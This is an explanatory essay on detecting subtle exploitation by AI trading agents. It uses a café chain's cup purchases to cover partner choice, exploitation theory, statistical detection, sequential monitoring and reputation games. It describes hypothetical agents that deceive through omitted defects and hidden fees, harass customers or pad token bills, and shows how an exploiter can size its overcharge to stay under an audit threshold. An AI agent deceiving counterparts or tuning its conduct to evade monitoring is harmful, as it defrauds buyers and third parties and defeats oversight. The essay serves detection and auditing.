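# Attributing harm to AI agents when exploitation is subtle or looks like bad luck

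## Subtle exploitation and why partner choice depends on noticing it

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that plans a step towards a goal, uses tools to carry it out, observes the result and repeats. Companies have begun to let agents buy, sell and bargain for them. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and its counterpart is the person or AI agent on the other side of a deal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the Australian government, describes three settings in which agents operate. Inside a single company, one organisation governs every agent. On a shared marketplace, several organisations work under common rules. On the open internet, agents deal with strangers under no central authority. A principal can control less by its own means on a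 shared marketplace than inside its own company, and less still on the open internet.

A principal can protect itself without help from any authority by no longer dealing with counterparts that treat it badly. Biologists call this partner choice, and it works only if the harmed party recognises that it was harmed and by whom. A buyer notices at once when a seller takes the money and ships nothing, but may never notice a price that is 6 per cent too high, because a rise in the seller's costs or a run of bad luck would look the same. Attribution means establishing that a loss occurred, that a given agent's conduct caused it, and that chance or ordinary skill does not explain it.

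### How partner choice keeps traders honest

In early models of cooperation, two players were locked together and could keep each other honest by retaliating. In the early 1990s biologists began to model animals and plants that could go elsewhere. Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, argue that the mere possibility of leaving stabilises many exchanges that no contract or court protects, because desertion hurts the deserted partner much as retaliation would. Their best-known case is the cleaner fish, which eats parasites off the skin of larger client fish and sometimes bites them. Clients confined to one cleaning station get worse service than those that can swim to another. Experimenters found a similar effect in wild vervet monkeys. A low-ranking female who alone could provide food for her group was groomed a great deal in return, and much less once a second female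 could provide it too.

Where partner choice works, the chooser responds to something closely tied to what it receives. The Hawaiian bobtail squid houses luminous bacteria, senses their light and gets rid of the dark ones. Yucca plants abort flowers in which a moth has laid too many eggs. A client fish can leave or chase a cleaner that bites it. Hammerstein and Noë contrast these cases with the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, whose males add to their seminal fluid a toxic protein that shortens the female's life. Choosy females could in principle force males to become less toxic, but they would need a way to test the fluid before mating.

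When detection is poor, the freedom to switch partners can even help cheats. *Game theory in biology*, a 2023 review, cites models in which switching makes cheating more effective because a cheat can exploit one partner after another. In these models, better detection counteracts the effect, and so do losses incurred by switching.

Experiments with people tend to give participants the missing information. In *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, participants watched two people each decide alone how to divide a resource, then chose one of them as a partner. The paper describes the best partner as both able and willing to provide benefits. A buyer who sees only a price cannot judge these separately, because an expensive seller may be inefficient or greedy. *Perceptual interventions ameliorate statistical discrimination in learning agents* models something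 closer to a market. Its agents see features of one another that may or may not correlate with quality, and they must commit to a partner before interacting. Each agent's payoff depends on its own behaviour as well as its partner's, so an agent cannot tell from a bad result alone whose behaviour caused it.

AI agents also have their own weaknesses in choosing partners. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), language-model agents delegated work to one of two peers over 50 rounds, in 30 separate runs. The agents typically settled on one peer within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs it was the worse one. A standard learning rule that keeps trying the option it has less data on mostly found the better peer. *SODE* (2026) proposes two measures of a related ability: how much more an agent cooperates with generous partners than with extortionate ones, and how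 far its cooperation drops after a betrayal. Both measures suit games in which betrayal is a visible move, so an agent could score well on them and still miss an overcharge that looks like an ordinary price.

### Gross and subtle cheating

The biologist Robert Trivers described the difficulty in 1971 in his work on reciprocal altruism, in which unrelated individuals exchange help now for help later. He distinguished gross cheating from subtle cheating. A gross cheat accepts help and gives none in return, and the victim can respond by withholding further help. A subtle cheat does return help, but always a little less than its partner would give if their positions were reversed.

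Subtle exploitation lasts for two reasons. First, the victim still gains from the relationship, though less than it would from an equitable one, so it would lose something by leaving. Second, as Trivers pointed out, a long human relationship may contain thousands of exchanges of different kinds of goods, and it is very difficult to add them up and decide whether an imbalance comes from chance or from small-scale cheating.

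Subtle exploitation in commerce similarly means gaining at a counterpart's expense in ways or amounts that the counterpart is unlikely to notice but would object to if it did.

### A buyer of paper cups

Suppose a chain of cafés has an AI agent that orders 100 cartons of paper cups every week from the AI agents of several wholesalers. The chain would pay up to $60 a carton before it gave up on paper cups. One wholesaler can supply them for $40, and well-informed buyers in a competitive market pay $46. The wholesaler's agent has several ways to make the chain pay about $49.

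The seller's agent can bargain hard. It opens at $58, lowers its price slowly, works out from the timing of the messages that the café chain's agent has a deadline, and stops at $49. The chain sees a nine-dollar discount. Higher paper prices or poor negotiating by the chain's own agent could explain why the price is not lower.

Selective disclosure means saying only true things while leaving out facts that would change the other side's decision. The wholesaler's agent quotes $46 a carton and truthfully states that the cups meet the food-safety standard, but omits that the latest batch has thinner walls. Staff start double-cupping one hot drink in fifteen, so serving the number of drinks that one carton used to cover now costs about $49. The chain sees only slightly higher cup consumption, which a cold month or careless staff would explain equally well.

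With a hidden fee, the wholesaler again quotes $46 but adds $3 to the invoice for "pallet handling". The chain sees the price it expected and a charge that resembles what honest suppliers bill for actual handling. If the chain's agent ranks wholesalers by their quotes, it leaves the fee out of the comparison.

In each of these cases the chain is about $3 a carton worse off than at the competitive price, so it cannot tell from the size of the loss whether misconduct caused it, or what kind.

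Harm to third parties doesn't show up in the chain's accounts. The wholesaler's agent charges an honest $46, adds nothing, and recovers its margin by imposing delivery schedules on a haulage firm whose drivers then wait unpaid at every stop. The chain could leave this wholesaler, but it sees a good supplier and has no loss to prompt it. The loss falls on the drivers, who blame traffic for their longer days and have no say in where the chain buys its cups. The usual concept of exploitation is also hard to apply here. *Exploitation's grounding problem* (2024) takes transactional exploitation to occur in a discrete transaction with an identifiable exploiter and an identifiable victim, but the drivers have no transaction with the wholesaler.

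### Loss, cause and fault

An accusation against the wholesaler's agent makes three claims that need different evidence: that the chain lost something, that this agent's conduct caused the loss, and that the conduct was exploitative rather than skilled or unlucky.

Whether there was a loss depends on the comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) separates harmful exploitation, which leaves the victim worse off than before, from mutually beneficial exploitation, in which both sides gain but one gains less than fairness requires. A victim of the mutually beneficial kind is better off than with no deal and worse off than with a fair one. For the cups at $49, three baselines give three answers:

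| Baseline | Price at the baseline | The chain's position at $49 |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | $60, the most it would pay | $11 a carton better off |
| Equal division of the gains from trade | $50 | $1 a carton better off |
| Competitive market | $46 | $3 a carton worse off |

The chain loses $300 a week, or $15,600 a year, compared with the competitive baseline, but it has no loss compared with the other two. A claim of loss is therefore incomplete without a stated baseline.

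Even when the chain does worse than an agreed baseline, the wholesaler's agent may not be the cause. To show that it was, the chain would have to know what it would have paid for the same order in the same week if the agent had behaved differently, and nobody can observe that price. The chain can compare other weeks and other sellers, but prices also vary for reasons unrelated to the agent's conduct. How many dealings the chain needs to distinguish the agent's effect from that variation is a statistical question.

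Fault is even harder to establish, because a seller can cause a loss innocently. The encyclopedia entry leaves open whether someone can exploit another by mistake. With people, an investigator can ask about motives, but this may not work with AI agents. Reid and colleagues caution that when they describe agents as "negotiating" or "colluding", they mean patterns of behaviour and their effects, without implying human-like intent. The principal's instructions don't always settle the matter either. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer-retention agent told to reduce cancellations, which discovers that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment that its operator never sought. The cup wholesaler may likewise have asked only for higher margins. An investigator would then have to judge the conduct itself by establishing which facts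 the agent had, which it left out, and whether the omission changed the order.

### Whether a hard bargain is exploitation

Most philosophers agree that exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of them, but they disagree about what makes the advantage unfair. This disagreement matters most in hard bargaining.

On one view, the outcome of a deal is enough to show exploitation. Every voluntary deal creates a surplus, the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept, and a deal is exploitative when one side takes a disproportionate share of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employer who gains $10 from an hour of work by someone who needs $2 to subsist. At a wage of $3, the employer keeps $7 of the $8 surplus, which seems plainly unfair even without proof of a lie or a threat.

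The equal-shares rule has trouble with the case of a hiker lost in the desert who buys a bottle of water from a stranger for $1,000. The stranger clearly looks like the exploiter. But if the hiker values staying alive at $1 million, the hiker receives 99.9 per cent of the surplus, so the rule makes the hiker the exploiter. Few current theories use an equality standard, partly for this reason. The standard is also hard to apply in markets, because the division of the surplus depends on the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept, which each has good reason to conceal.

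On the rival view, whether a gain is exploitative depends on how it was obtained. Alan Wertheimer, the view's best-known defender, uses as a benchmark the price a good would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market without unequal information or undue pressure. At that price, neither side takes special advantage of defects in the other's decision-making or special vulnerabilities in the other's situation. John Locke held a similar view in the seventeenth century. He thought a merchant could fairly sell corn at a high price in a town near famine if that was the market price there, but could not fairly charge the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally sold for 100. On this view, a large gain is wrong if it was won by deception, pressure or the abuse of a weakness, but not if it was won by patience and skill.

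The boundaries of exploitation are also blurred. Information is costly to acquire, and universities charge for it without exploiting anyone. Someone who forgot to bring lunch will pay more for a sandwich, and the seller does nothing wrong by accepting. The encyclopedia suggests that the source and degree of the pressure matter, including whether the buyer forgot the lunch or a thief took it. Suppose the café chain's agent raises its offer whenever a message contains the words "final offer", and the wholesaler's agent learns to put them in every message. That could be seen as good negotiating or as abuse of a defect in the other side's decision-making.

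Several conclusions depend on which view one takes. Suppose an experiment finds that stronger AI negotiators regularly obtain better prices from weaker ones. If any large one-sided gain counts as exploitation, the experiment has found it. If the gain must come from deception, pressure or abuse of a weakness, the experiment has so far found only unequal skill. An auditor who takes the outcome view needs only the prices and each side's limits, while one who takes the other view needs the messages and evidence of what each agent knew when it sent them. The error rate changes too, because a test that flags a skilful but honest seller is correct on the outcome view and produces a false positive on the other. The choice matters much less for hidden fees, since a fee that works by misleading the buyer is already deception. Selective disclosure falls in between, because Wertheimer's critics deny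 that unequal information is always unfair.

If another wholesaler reliably charges $46, the café chain can switch without settling the dispute or judging anyone's character. It needs that judgment if it wants to do more than leave, such as warn other buyers or demand its money back.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

Recent technical work uses "attribution" in a different sense. Chocron and colleagues define agent attribution as determining, from an observed interaction, which operator deployed the agent. They start with a victim who can see the harm but not who is behind it. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack but had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the source from the traffic. The companies made the connection only when their investigations met.

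The proposed method relies on "canaries", distinctive signals that an authorised investigator places where the agent will read them. The investigator records when the agent reads a canary, then asks the company hosting the underlying language model to search its logs from that short period for the signal. A match identifies a customer account. An odd reference code is enough if the operator is careless. If the operator filters or paraphrases incoming text, the investigator uses content that the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone, so that removing the signal also spoils the agent's work. The method requires the hosting company's cooperation and does not cover agents whose models run entirely on their operator's own machines.

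The café chain has the opposite problem, because it knows who its wholesaler is but not whether anything is wrong. Tracing would help if a wholesaler with a bad reputation came back under a new name, a kind of serial exploitation that partner switching makes possible, but it would not show whether the extra $3 paid for pallets.

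## How many dealings it takes to tell exploitation from bad luck

The café chain orders cups every week, so it doesn't have to judge the wholesaler on a single invoice. Over many orders, bad luck tends to cancel out, leaving the excess from a seller that always charges a little too much. The number of orders the chain needs to detect the overcharging depends on how large that excess is compared with the ordinary variation in prices.

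### The sample size for a hidden take

Suppose the chain knows the competitive price and records how far above or below it each order came out, in per cent. With an honest seller, these deviations average zero. Their standard deviation is s = 10 per cent of the price, so about two in three orders land within 10 per cent of the competitive price. An exploitative seller adds a hidden take d to every order.

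If the deviations are independent, the average of n of them has a standard deviation of only s/√n. The chain draws a line somewhere above zero and suspects the seller when the average exceeds it. To wrongly suspect an honest seller only 5 per cent of the time, it must draw the line 1.645 of these smaller standard deviations above zero. Statisticians write this multiplier as z_α. The chain also wants 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of flagging a seller that does exploit. An exploiter's average scatters around d, and it exceeds the line 80 per cent of the time if d lies a further 0.842 standard deviations above the line. This second multiplier is z_β. So d must equal (z_α + z_β) s/√n, and solving for n gives:

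n = (z_α + z_β)² s² / d²

For a take of 2 per cent, n is 2.487² × 10² / 2², or about 155 deals. For a take of 1 per cent, it is about 619 deals. The table applies this to the chain's weekly orders at a competitive price of $46 a carton.

| Hidden take per carton | False-positive rate | Deals needed for 80% power | Time at one order a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 (6.5%) | 5% | 15 | 3½ months |
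| $0.92 (2%) | 5% | 155 | 3 years |
| $0.46 (1%) | 5% | 619 | 12 years |
| $0.92 (2%) | 0.1% | 387 | 7½ years |

The chain would discover the $3 overcharge within a few months if it knew the competitive price and kept records. It would need twelve years to detect a take of 46 cents, and by then the wholesaler may have changed its prices, software and owner. The number of deals needed is also proportional to the square of the scatter, s, so the chain gains more by reducing s than by waiting. If comparing only orders of the same size and delivery date halved s to 5 per cent, the chain could detect the 2 per cent take in 39 deals.

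### What a careful exploiter can still take

A seller who knows roughly how many deals the chain will review can also use the formula to choose a take small enough to stay below the detection threshold. Because d varies with 1/√n, if the chain reviews four times as many deals, the seller must halve its take per deal. But it collects this smaller amount four times as often, so its total take, which grows with √n, doubles.

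Suppose an honest seller has a 5 per cent chance of being flagged, and the wholesaler will accept a 10 per cent chance. Over 155 weekly orders of $4,600 each, the wholesaler can take about $13 an order, or $2,080 in all. Over 620 orders it can take less than $7 an order, but the total rises to about $4,160. The chain never reduces the total to zero, but does limit it severely. At $3 a carton, the wholesaler would have collected $46,500 over the first 155 orders.

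Communication theory has a close parallel. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012) proves that a sender who hides a message in a noisy channel can send at most on the order of √n bits in n uses of the channel without being detected. If the sender tries to send more, either a watcher detects the message or the receiver can't decode it reliably.

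This calculation assumes the seller decides in advance how much to take, but in a long relationship the seller can also adapt to what the buyer does.

### Why most flagged sellers may be honest

A test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate flags 5 per cent of honest sellers. The share of flagged sellers who are honest is a different figure, which depends on how common exploitation is (the base rate).

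Suppose a marketplace tests 1,000 sellers, of whom 50 take a hidden 2 per cent. With 155 deals per seller and 80 per cent power, the test flags about 40 of the 50 exploiters. It also flags 5 per cent of the 950 honest sellers, or about 48. A flagged seller is therefore more likely to be honest than not, even though the test is working as designed.

The marketplace can demand stronger evidence by lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent. The test then flags about one honest seller and still catches 40 of the 50 exploiters, but it needs 387 deals per seller. If the marketplace lowers the rate without collecting more deals, power falls to about 27 per cent and the test catches only about 14 exploiters.

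It could also retest only the 88 sellers it flagged, using 155 fresh deals from each. About 32 exploiters and two or three honest sellers would fail both times. This requires fewer deals than collecting 387 from every seller, but it works only if the honest sellers failed the first time through bad luck, because an honest seller with permanently higher costs would fail again.

How many false positives a buyer can tolerate depends on what it does next. If the café chain wrongly suspects an honest wholesaler and merely moves its order to another, the wholesaler loses one customer. A public accusation can do far more damage. *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (Gill, Fenton and colleagues, 2021) discusses the Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk, whom police arrested in 2001 on suspicion of murdering patients. She received a life sentence and was not declared innocent until 2010.

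### Pooling deals from many buyers

Few buyers deal with one seller 155 times. A buyer with five deals has only a 12 per cent chance of detecting a 2 per cent take, not much higher than the 5 per cent chance of flagging an honest seller. But if 31 buyers pool five deals each, they have 155 and reach 80 per cent power in five weeks, instead of the three years one buyer would need. This assumes that they contribute all their deals, not just the ones they were unhappy with.

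Pooling also limits how much a careful exploiter can take. If the 31 buyers each review their own five orders, the wholesaler can take about $370 from each at a 10 per cent risk per review, or $11,600 in total. If they review the orders together, it can take only about $2,080 in total at the same risk.

These gains depend on independent errors. Suppose instead that any two of the pooled deviations have a correlation r, perhaps because a rise in paper prices affected all of them. The variance of the average, which is the square of its standard deviation, is then

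s² (1 + (n − 1) r) / n

and as n grows this approaches r s² instead of zero. With r = 0.05, a correlation so weak that a scatter plot would barely show it, the standard deviation of the average never falls below about 2.2 per cent of the price. That is more than the 2 per cent take the buyers are looking for. The 155 deals carry as much information as 18 independent ones, and a million deals would carry as much as 20. At this correlation no pool of any size can detect a take below about 5.6 per cent with 80 per cent power and 5 per cent false positives.

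Buyers who overlook the correlation make a worse mistake. They would use the threshold meant for 155 independent deals, and an honest seller would then cross it 29 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.

A correlation of this size is plausible among AI agents. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents built on 20 language models bid in simulated auctions, with each model deployed under three different prompts. They removed the part of each bid that the order's visible features could explain. The remainders had an average correlation of 0.053 between two deployments of the same model and practically zero between different models. The same-model correlation varied by developer, from 0.17 down to slightly below zero. The agents in each pair were bidding on the same orders, so the correlation might be lower for buyers with different orders. Still,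 a pool of 31 buyers whose agents all run on one model cannot assume that r is zero.

The correlation is much higher when agents estimate a quantity that has a true value, such as what a carton of cups ought to cost the buyers. For *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Across the questions, the correlation between the errors of two answers was 0.906 when they came from the same model and 0.591 when they came from different models. Thirty answers were therefore worth 1.1 independent ones at the higher correlation and 1.65 at the lower. Averaging the answers of thirty agents gave an error that was a median of 1.7 per cent smaller than a single agent's, whereas thirty independent and unbiased answers would have reduced the error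 by at least 74 per cent. Letting the agents debate made them agree more but did not remove the shared error.

Agents from different developers can still make highly correlated errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 questions that had already been resolved. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Using more accurate models may not help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Xu and colleagues suggest that their bidding agents behaved so differently because bidding has no single right answer, whereas competent forecasters all approach the same truth and are wrong together when they miss it. Transaction prices may therefore be close to independent even where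 AI opinions about those prices are not.

### Comparison with other sellers

The buyers can remove one source of correlation by comparing each price with what other wholesalers charged in the same week. If a pulp shortage raises every price by 5 per cent, the percentage difference between sellers stays the same. The comparison adds some noise because the other sellers' prices also vary. If s stays the same, the buyers need 171 deals instead of 155 when they compare against ten sellers, and 310 when they compare against only one. In practice, they may need fewer deals than they would without the comparison, because it also removes the part of s that shared shocks caused.

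It removes shared exploitation as well. If every wholesaler adds a hidden 2 per cent, none of them stands out.

A comparison also cannot remove innocent differences between sellers. One wholesaler has an expensive warehouse, another delivers to difficult addresses, and a third replaces damaged cartons. Each difference affects all of that seller's deals, so the deals are correlated and averaging over more of them does not remove the effect. Suppose honest sellers' long-run average prices vary with a standard deviation of 2 per cent. Even with unlimited data, the buyers must set their threshold 3.3 per cent above the market average to keep false positives at 5 per cent, and an otherwise average seller with a hidden take of 2 per cent will never cross it.

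Xu and colleagues measured such a floor in a real market. They searched 24 days of auctions, in which specialised firms bid for the right to assemble the next block of Ethereum transactions, for pairs of bidders whose unexplained bids moved together. Many pairs did so for lawful reasons, for example because one operator ran several bidding identities. A screen that wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent pairs would have to ignore any correlation below a floor between 0.50 and 0.81, depending on how many of the lawfully linked pairs the researchers first removed. More data hardly helped. Among the 55 pairs with the longest shared history, using thirty times as many rounds reduced the correlation expected from chance alone from 0.153 to 0.028, but the level that the top 5 per cent of real pairs exceeded fell only from 0.910 to 0.893.

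Comparing hospitals poses the same difficulty, because those that accept sicker patients will lose more of them. Analysts therefore compare each hospital's deaths with the number expected from its patients' condition. Buyers could similarly adjust for order size, distance and payment terms. But they can adjust only for what someone has recorded, and a seller knows its own costs far better than its customers do.

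### Watching a seller continuously

Under the sample-size formula, the chain should wait for 155 orders and then test once. A buyer will want to test sooner. But if the chain repeats the ordinary test after every order and stops at the first suspicious result, each test adds another chance of a false alarm, and the chain will eventually flag every honest seller. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) compares this to p-hacking, which means analysing data repeatedly until a result looks significant.

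In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that lets the data be checked after every observation. After each order, the chain calculates how many times more probable the price would be from a seller with a 2 per cent take than from an honest one, and adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running score. With the numbers used here, an order 10 per cent above the competitive price adds 0.18, an order at the competitive price subtracts 0.02, and an order 10 per cent below it subtracts 0.22. The chain flags the seller if the score reaches 2.77, clears it if the score falls to −1.56, and otherwise places another order. These limits correspond to 5 per cent false positives and 80 per cent power. On average the test ends after about 95 orders if the seller exploits and 67 if it is honest, although an unlucky run can take more than 155.

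Wald's test stops once it clears a seller, so it misses any cheating that starts later. Continuing the score doesn't solve this, because a long honest period drives it far below zero, and the seller can then cheat for some time before it rises enough to raise suspicion. Medical statisticians faced the same problem and reset the score to zero whenever it would have become negative. *Severe head injury in children*, a study of intensive care in England and Wales, used this rule when testing whether the odds of death had doubled. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, recommends it because it quickly reveals a decline that follows a run of good results.

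Because the score cannot fall below zero, monitoring never ends with a seller being cleared, and every honest seller will eventually trigger a false alarm. The chain can control how often this happens. With an alarm limit of 4.6, which the head-injury study used, an honest cup seller would trigger a false alarm roughly every 5,000 orders, while a seller that began taking 2 per cent would trigger an alarm after fewer than 200. For one buyer and one seller, that is an excellent trade-off. But a marketplace that watched 1,000 honest sellers, each with one order a week, would have to deal with about ten false alarms a year.

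Such tests work fairly well on real records. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied a version of Wald's test to 23,020 heart bypass operations in Massachusetts. The test raised six yearly alerts at three hospitals, while the state's reports had identified five at two hospitals.

Newer methods replace Wald's score with a bet. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the seller is dishonest, at odds that would be fair if the seller were honest. Against an honest seller, the gambler's wealth does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 5 per cent. The chain can therefore check the wealth as often as it likes and flag the seller at $20, without raising the chance of wrongly flagging an honest seller above 5 per cent.

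Gauthier and colleagues use this method to check whether players in a repeated game could have done better by acting differently. They prove an upper bound on the average time to detection that, apart from a slowly changing logarithm, grows with the inverse square of the deviation. Even with constant monitoring, then, halving the deviation roughly quadruples the bound. For a deviation of 2 per cent of the range of possible payoffs and a limit of $20, the bound is about 261,000 rounds. This is very cautious because the bound has to hold for any pattern of payoffs within the range, and actual detection can be much faster.

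Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, apply the same idea to a hidden charge. Language model providers usually bill by the token, a word or piece of a word. The same text can be divided into tokens in several ways, and the customer sees only the text, so a dishonest provider can report "Morocco" as three tokens when the model produced one. The auditor asks a series of questions and compares the number of tokens billed for each answer with the average number the model would have used for that text. In one set of experiments, each surplus token raised the gambler's wealth by 7 per cent and each missing token lowered it by the same percentage. Within about 70 answers, the test caught simulated cheats that added between one and three tokens per answer. It raised no false alarms in 150 audits of each of three honest providers.

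Velasco and colleagues simulated the providers and their cheating, and the auditor needed access to the model's internal probabilities to calculate an honest bill. They expect detection to become harder if a provider reduces its overcharge over time. However, an auditor can run the test on old bills that customers have kept, which a provider cannot revise after learning of the audit.

### What a proven price gap leaves open

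Suppose the chain has collected enough orders to establish beyond reasonable doubt that the wholesaler charges 2 per cent more than comparable sellers. That rules out chance, but higher warehouse costs or poor negotiating by the chain could still explain the gap.

Investigators of suspicious hospital deaths face this problem. Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) point out in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* that when deaths cluster around a nurse, investigators have to work out whether there was a crime at all or the deaths had other causes, whereas in an ordinary murder case they know there was a homicide and have to find out who committed it. The Royal Statistical Society published the report after several prominent trials in which statistical evidence was misused.

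Hospital monitoring offers a sensible way to use such a sign. Marshall and Mohammed (2007), in *Case-mix and the use of control charts in monitoring mortality rates*, treat a death rate outside the 99.9 per cent limits as a reason to look for causes. Since 2007, a team at Imperial College has run monthly checks on deaths in England in 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, the team assesses each alert individually before writing to the hospital. One early alert was critical in starting the investigation of Stafford Hospital, where investigators examined the care itself and found severe failings in emergency care.

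The token auditor has fewer innocent explanations to rule out, because it can calculate an honest bill and a provider has no legitimate reason to report tokens that the model did not produce. The café chain can't calculate an honest price for cups in the same way, so it would have to ask the wholesaler what the extra 92 cents paid for and check the answer against delivery records, costs and the messages its agent sent.

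## What repeated-game theory says about trust under noisy observation

A buyer that cannot prove an overcharge may still hope that its wholesaler will behave well to protect future business. Economists work out when this hope is justified using repeated games, in which players face the same choice many times and weigh an immediate gain against its effect on later rounds. The problem is harder when buyers see how deals turn out but not how the seller behaved.

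### What it costs to deter hidden cheating

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, analyse a small game that fits the cup trade well. One long-lived wholesaler serves a succession of cafés, each of which orders once. The wholesaler ships either sturdy or thin cups, and the café places a large or small order without knowing which cups it will get. Each cell of the table lists the wholesaler's payoff first and the café's second.

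| | Large order | Small order |
|---|---|---|
| Sturdy cups | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Thin cups | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Shipping thin cups earns the wholesaler 1 more than shipping sturdy ones, whatever the café orders. The café does better with a large order only if it thinks sturdy cups are more likely than thin ones. If they traded only once, the wholesaler would ship thin cups and the café would order little, so each would get 1. With sturdy cups and a large order, the wholesaler would get 2 and the café 3.

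Later cafés never learn which cups the wholesaler shipped, only whether each order turned out well or badly. Suppose that 10 per cent of sturdy orders and 40 per cent of thin ones turn out badly. Shipping thin cups gains the wholesaler 1 but raises the chance of a bad outcome by 30 percentage points. To deter it, each bad outcome must therefore cost the wholesaler at least 1/0.3, or 3.33, in future business. But an honest wholesaler suffers the same loss on 10 per cent of its orders. That costs it 0.33 an order on average, so it keeps 1.67 of the 2 it would earn if cafés could see the cups.

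If p is the chance of a good outcome with sturdy cups and q the chance with thin ones, the most that a patient wholesaler can earn is

2 − (1 − p) / (p − q)

as long as 2p is greater than 1 + q. This maximum falls quickly as cheating becomes harder to see. If only 20 per cent of thin orders turn out badly, the loss needed to deter cheating rises to 10, and an honest wholesaler forfeits 1 an order. It then earns no more than it would without any trust.

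### How a patient seller gains from a little doubt

That calculation assumes the cafés know that the wholesaler cares only about profit. Fudenberg and Levine (1992), in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, studied what happens when buyers are unsure. In the cup game, the cafés might think there is a small chance that the wholesaler is a "commitment type" that always ships sturdy cups, even when thin ones would be more profitable. A sufficiently patient wholesaler that cares only about profit then earns close to 2 an order in every equilibrium (a combination of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing only its own). This holds even at the noise level where the wholesaler could earn only 1 if the cafés knew its motives.

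The wholesaler gains because it can imitate the honest type. While cafés expect thin cups, its better results raise their estimate that it is honest. Suppose that estimate starts at 1 per cent, cafés expect any wholesaler that isn't the honest type to cheat every time, and they know that bad outcomes occur 10 per cent of the time with sturdy cups and 20 per cent with thin ones. Imitation then takes about 125 orders to bring the estimate to 50 per cent, the point at which cafés switch to large orders. A patient wholesaler will accept that delay, but one that expects to leave the market within a year won't.

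The most profitable reputation for a wholesaler is one for shipping sturdy cups just over half the time, because cafés place large orders as long as sturdy cups are more likely than thin ones. A wholesaler that could convince cafés it did this would earn almost 2.5 an order, compared with 2 for always being honest.

### Why the reputation wears out

A seller with a good reputation also risks less trust by cheating, because a bad outcome changes a confident buyer's belief less. Under Bayes' rule, a café multiplies the odds that the wholesaler is honest by the probability of the outcome from an honest seller, divided by its probability from a cheating one. A bad outcome has a 10 per cent chance with an honest seller and a 20 per cent chance with a cheating one, so it halves the odds. If the café's trust starts at 99 per cent, the odds are 99 to 1. They fall to 49.5 to 1, which reduces trust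 to 98 per cent. The same outcome would reduce trust of 50 per cent to 33 per cent. Each good outcome multiplies the odds by 1.125, so six good outcomes more than offset one bad one.

Thin cups raise the chance of a bad outcome by only ten percentage points, so cheating once lowers trust in the wholesaler by about a tenth of that single percentage point on average. The next café will still place a large order. But if the wholesaler cheats every time, trust falls from 99 to 50 per cent in about 100 orders.

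Cripps and colleagues prove that something like this must eventually happen in every equilibrium. Their argument starts from the fact that a café's beliefs settle down as evidence accumulates, so that each new outcome changes them very little. Suppose beliefs settled while the cafés still thought that a profit-seeking wholesaler might be the honest type. If the two types behaved differently, outcomes would continue to reveal which one the cafés faced, and beliefs would continue to move. So the profit-seeking wholesaler would have to behave just like the honest one. But cafés that expected this would have no reason to react to a bad outcome, and the wholesaler could then ship thin cups without losing anything. The cafés must therefore eventually learn that the wholesaler is profit-seeking.

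This is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's result. They fix the initial doubt and ask what a very patient seller earns on average, counted from the start of the game. Cripps and colleagues also fix the seller's patience and ask what happens in the distant future, which contributes little to that average. A seller can profit from its reputation for years and still lose it. The late customers suffer, and a café that starts buying today may not know whether it is early or late.

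The proof assumes that the wholesaler's type never changes. It also assumes that any outcome can follow any conduct, so no single outcome is conclusive, but that the frequencies of enough outcomes reveal how the wholesaler has behaved. Finally, the reputation must be for conduct that would not be worthwhile in a single meeting, such as shipping sturdy cups. The result would not hold if cafés could see the cups, because one thin carton would expose the wholesaler, and the threat of losing all trust could keep it honest indefinitely.

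*Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) extends the result to a single long-lived buyer whose beliefs are private. If the buyer hides how much it trusts the seller, the seller may not know at first when it can deviate with little consequence. But once the buyer is nearly convinced that the seller is honest and acts accordingly, the seller eventually becomes nearly certain of the buyer's trust, and the same temptation returns.

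Cripps and colleagues conclude that a reputation lasts only if something keeps renewing buyers' uncertainty. A wholesaler might change owners, for example, or replace the software that runs its agent. If there were a 5 per cent chance before every order that an honest wholesaler had turned into a cheating one, cafés' trust in it could never exceed 95 per cent. A bad outcome would then lower trust from 95 to about 90 per cent, instead of from 99 to 98, which would give the wholesaler a reason to stay honest.

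### Punishing quickly, slowly or in blocks

Buyers can also deter cheating with a fixed rule, such as dropping a wholesaler after a certain number of bad outcomes. Suppose 10 per cent of an honest wholesaler's orders turn out badly, and 20 per cent of a cheating one's. If buyers drop a wholesaler after one bad outcome, the cheat lasts five orders on average and the honest wholesaler ten. If they wait for five bad outcomes, the honest wholesaler lasts 50 orders on average, but the cheat lasts 25. A wholesaler with a clean record can also have four bad outcomes before it loses anything.

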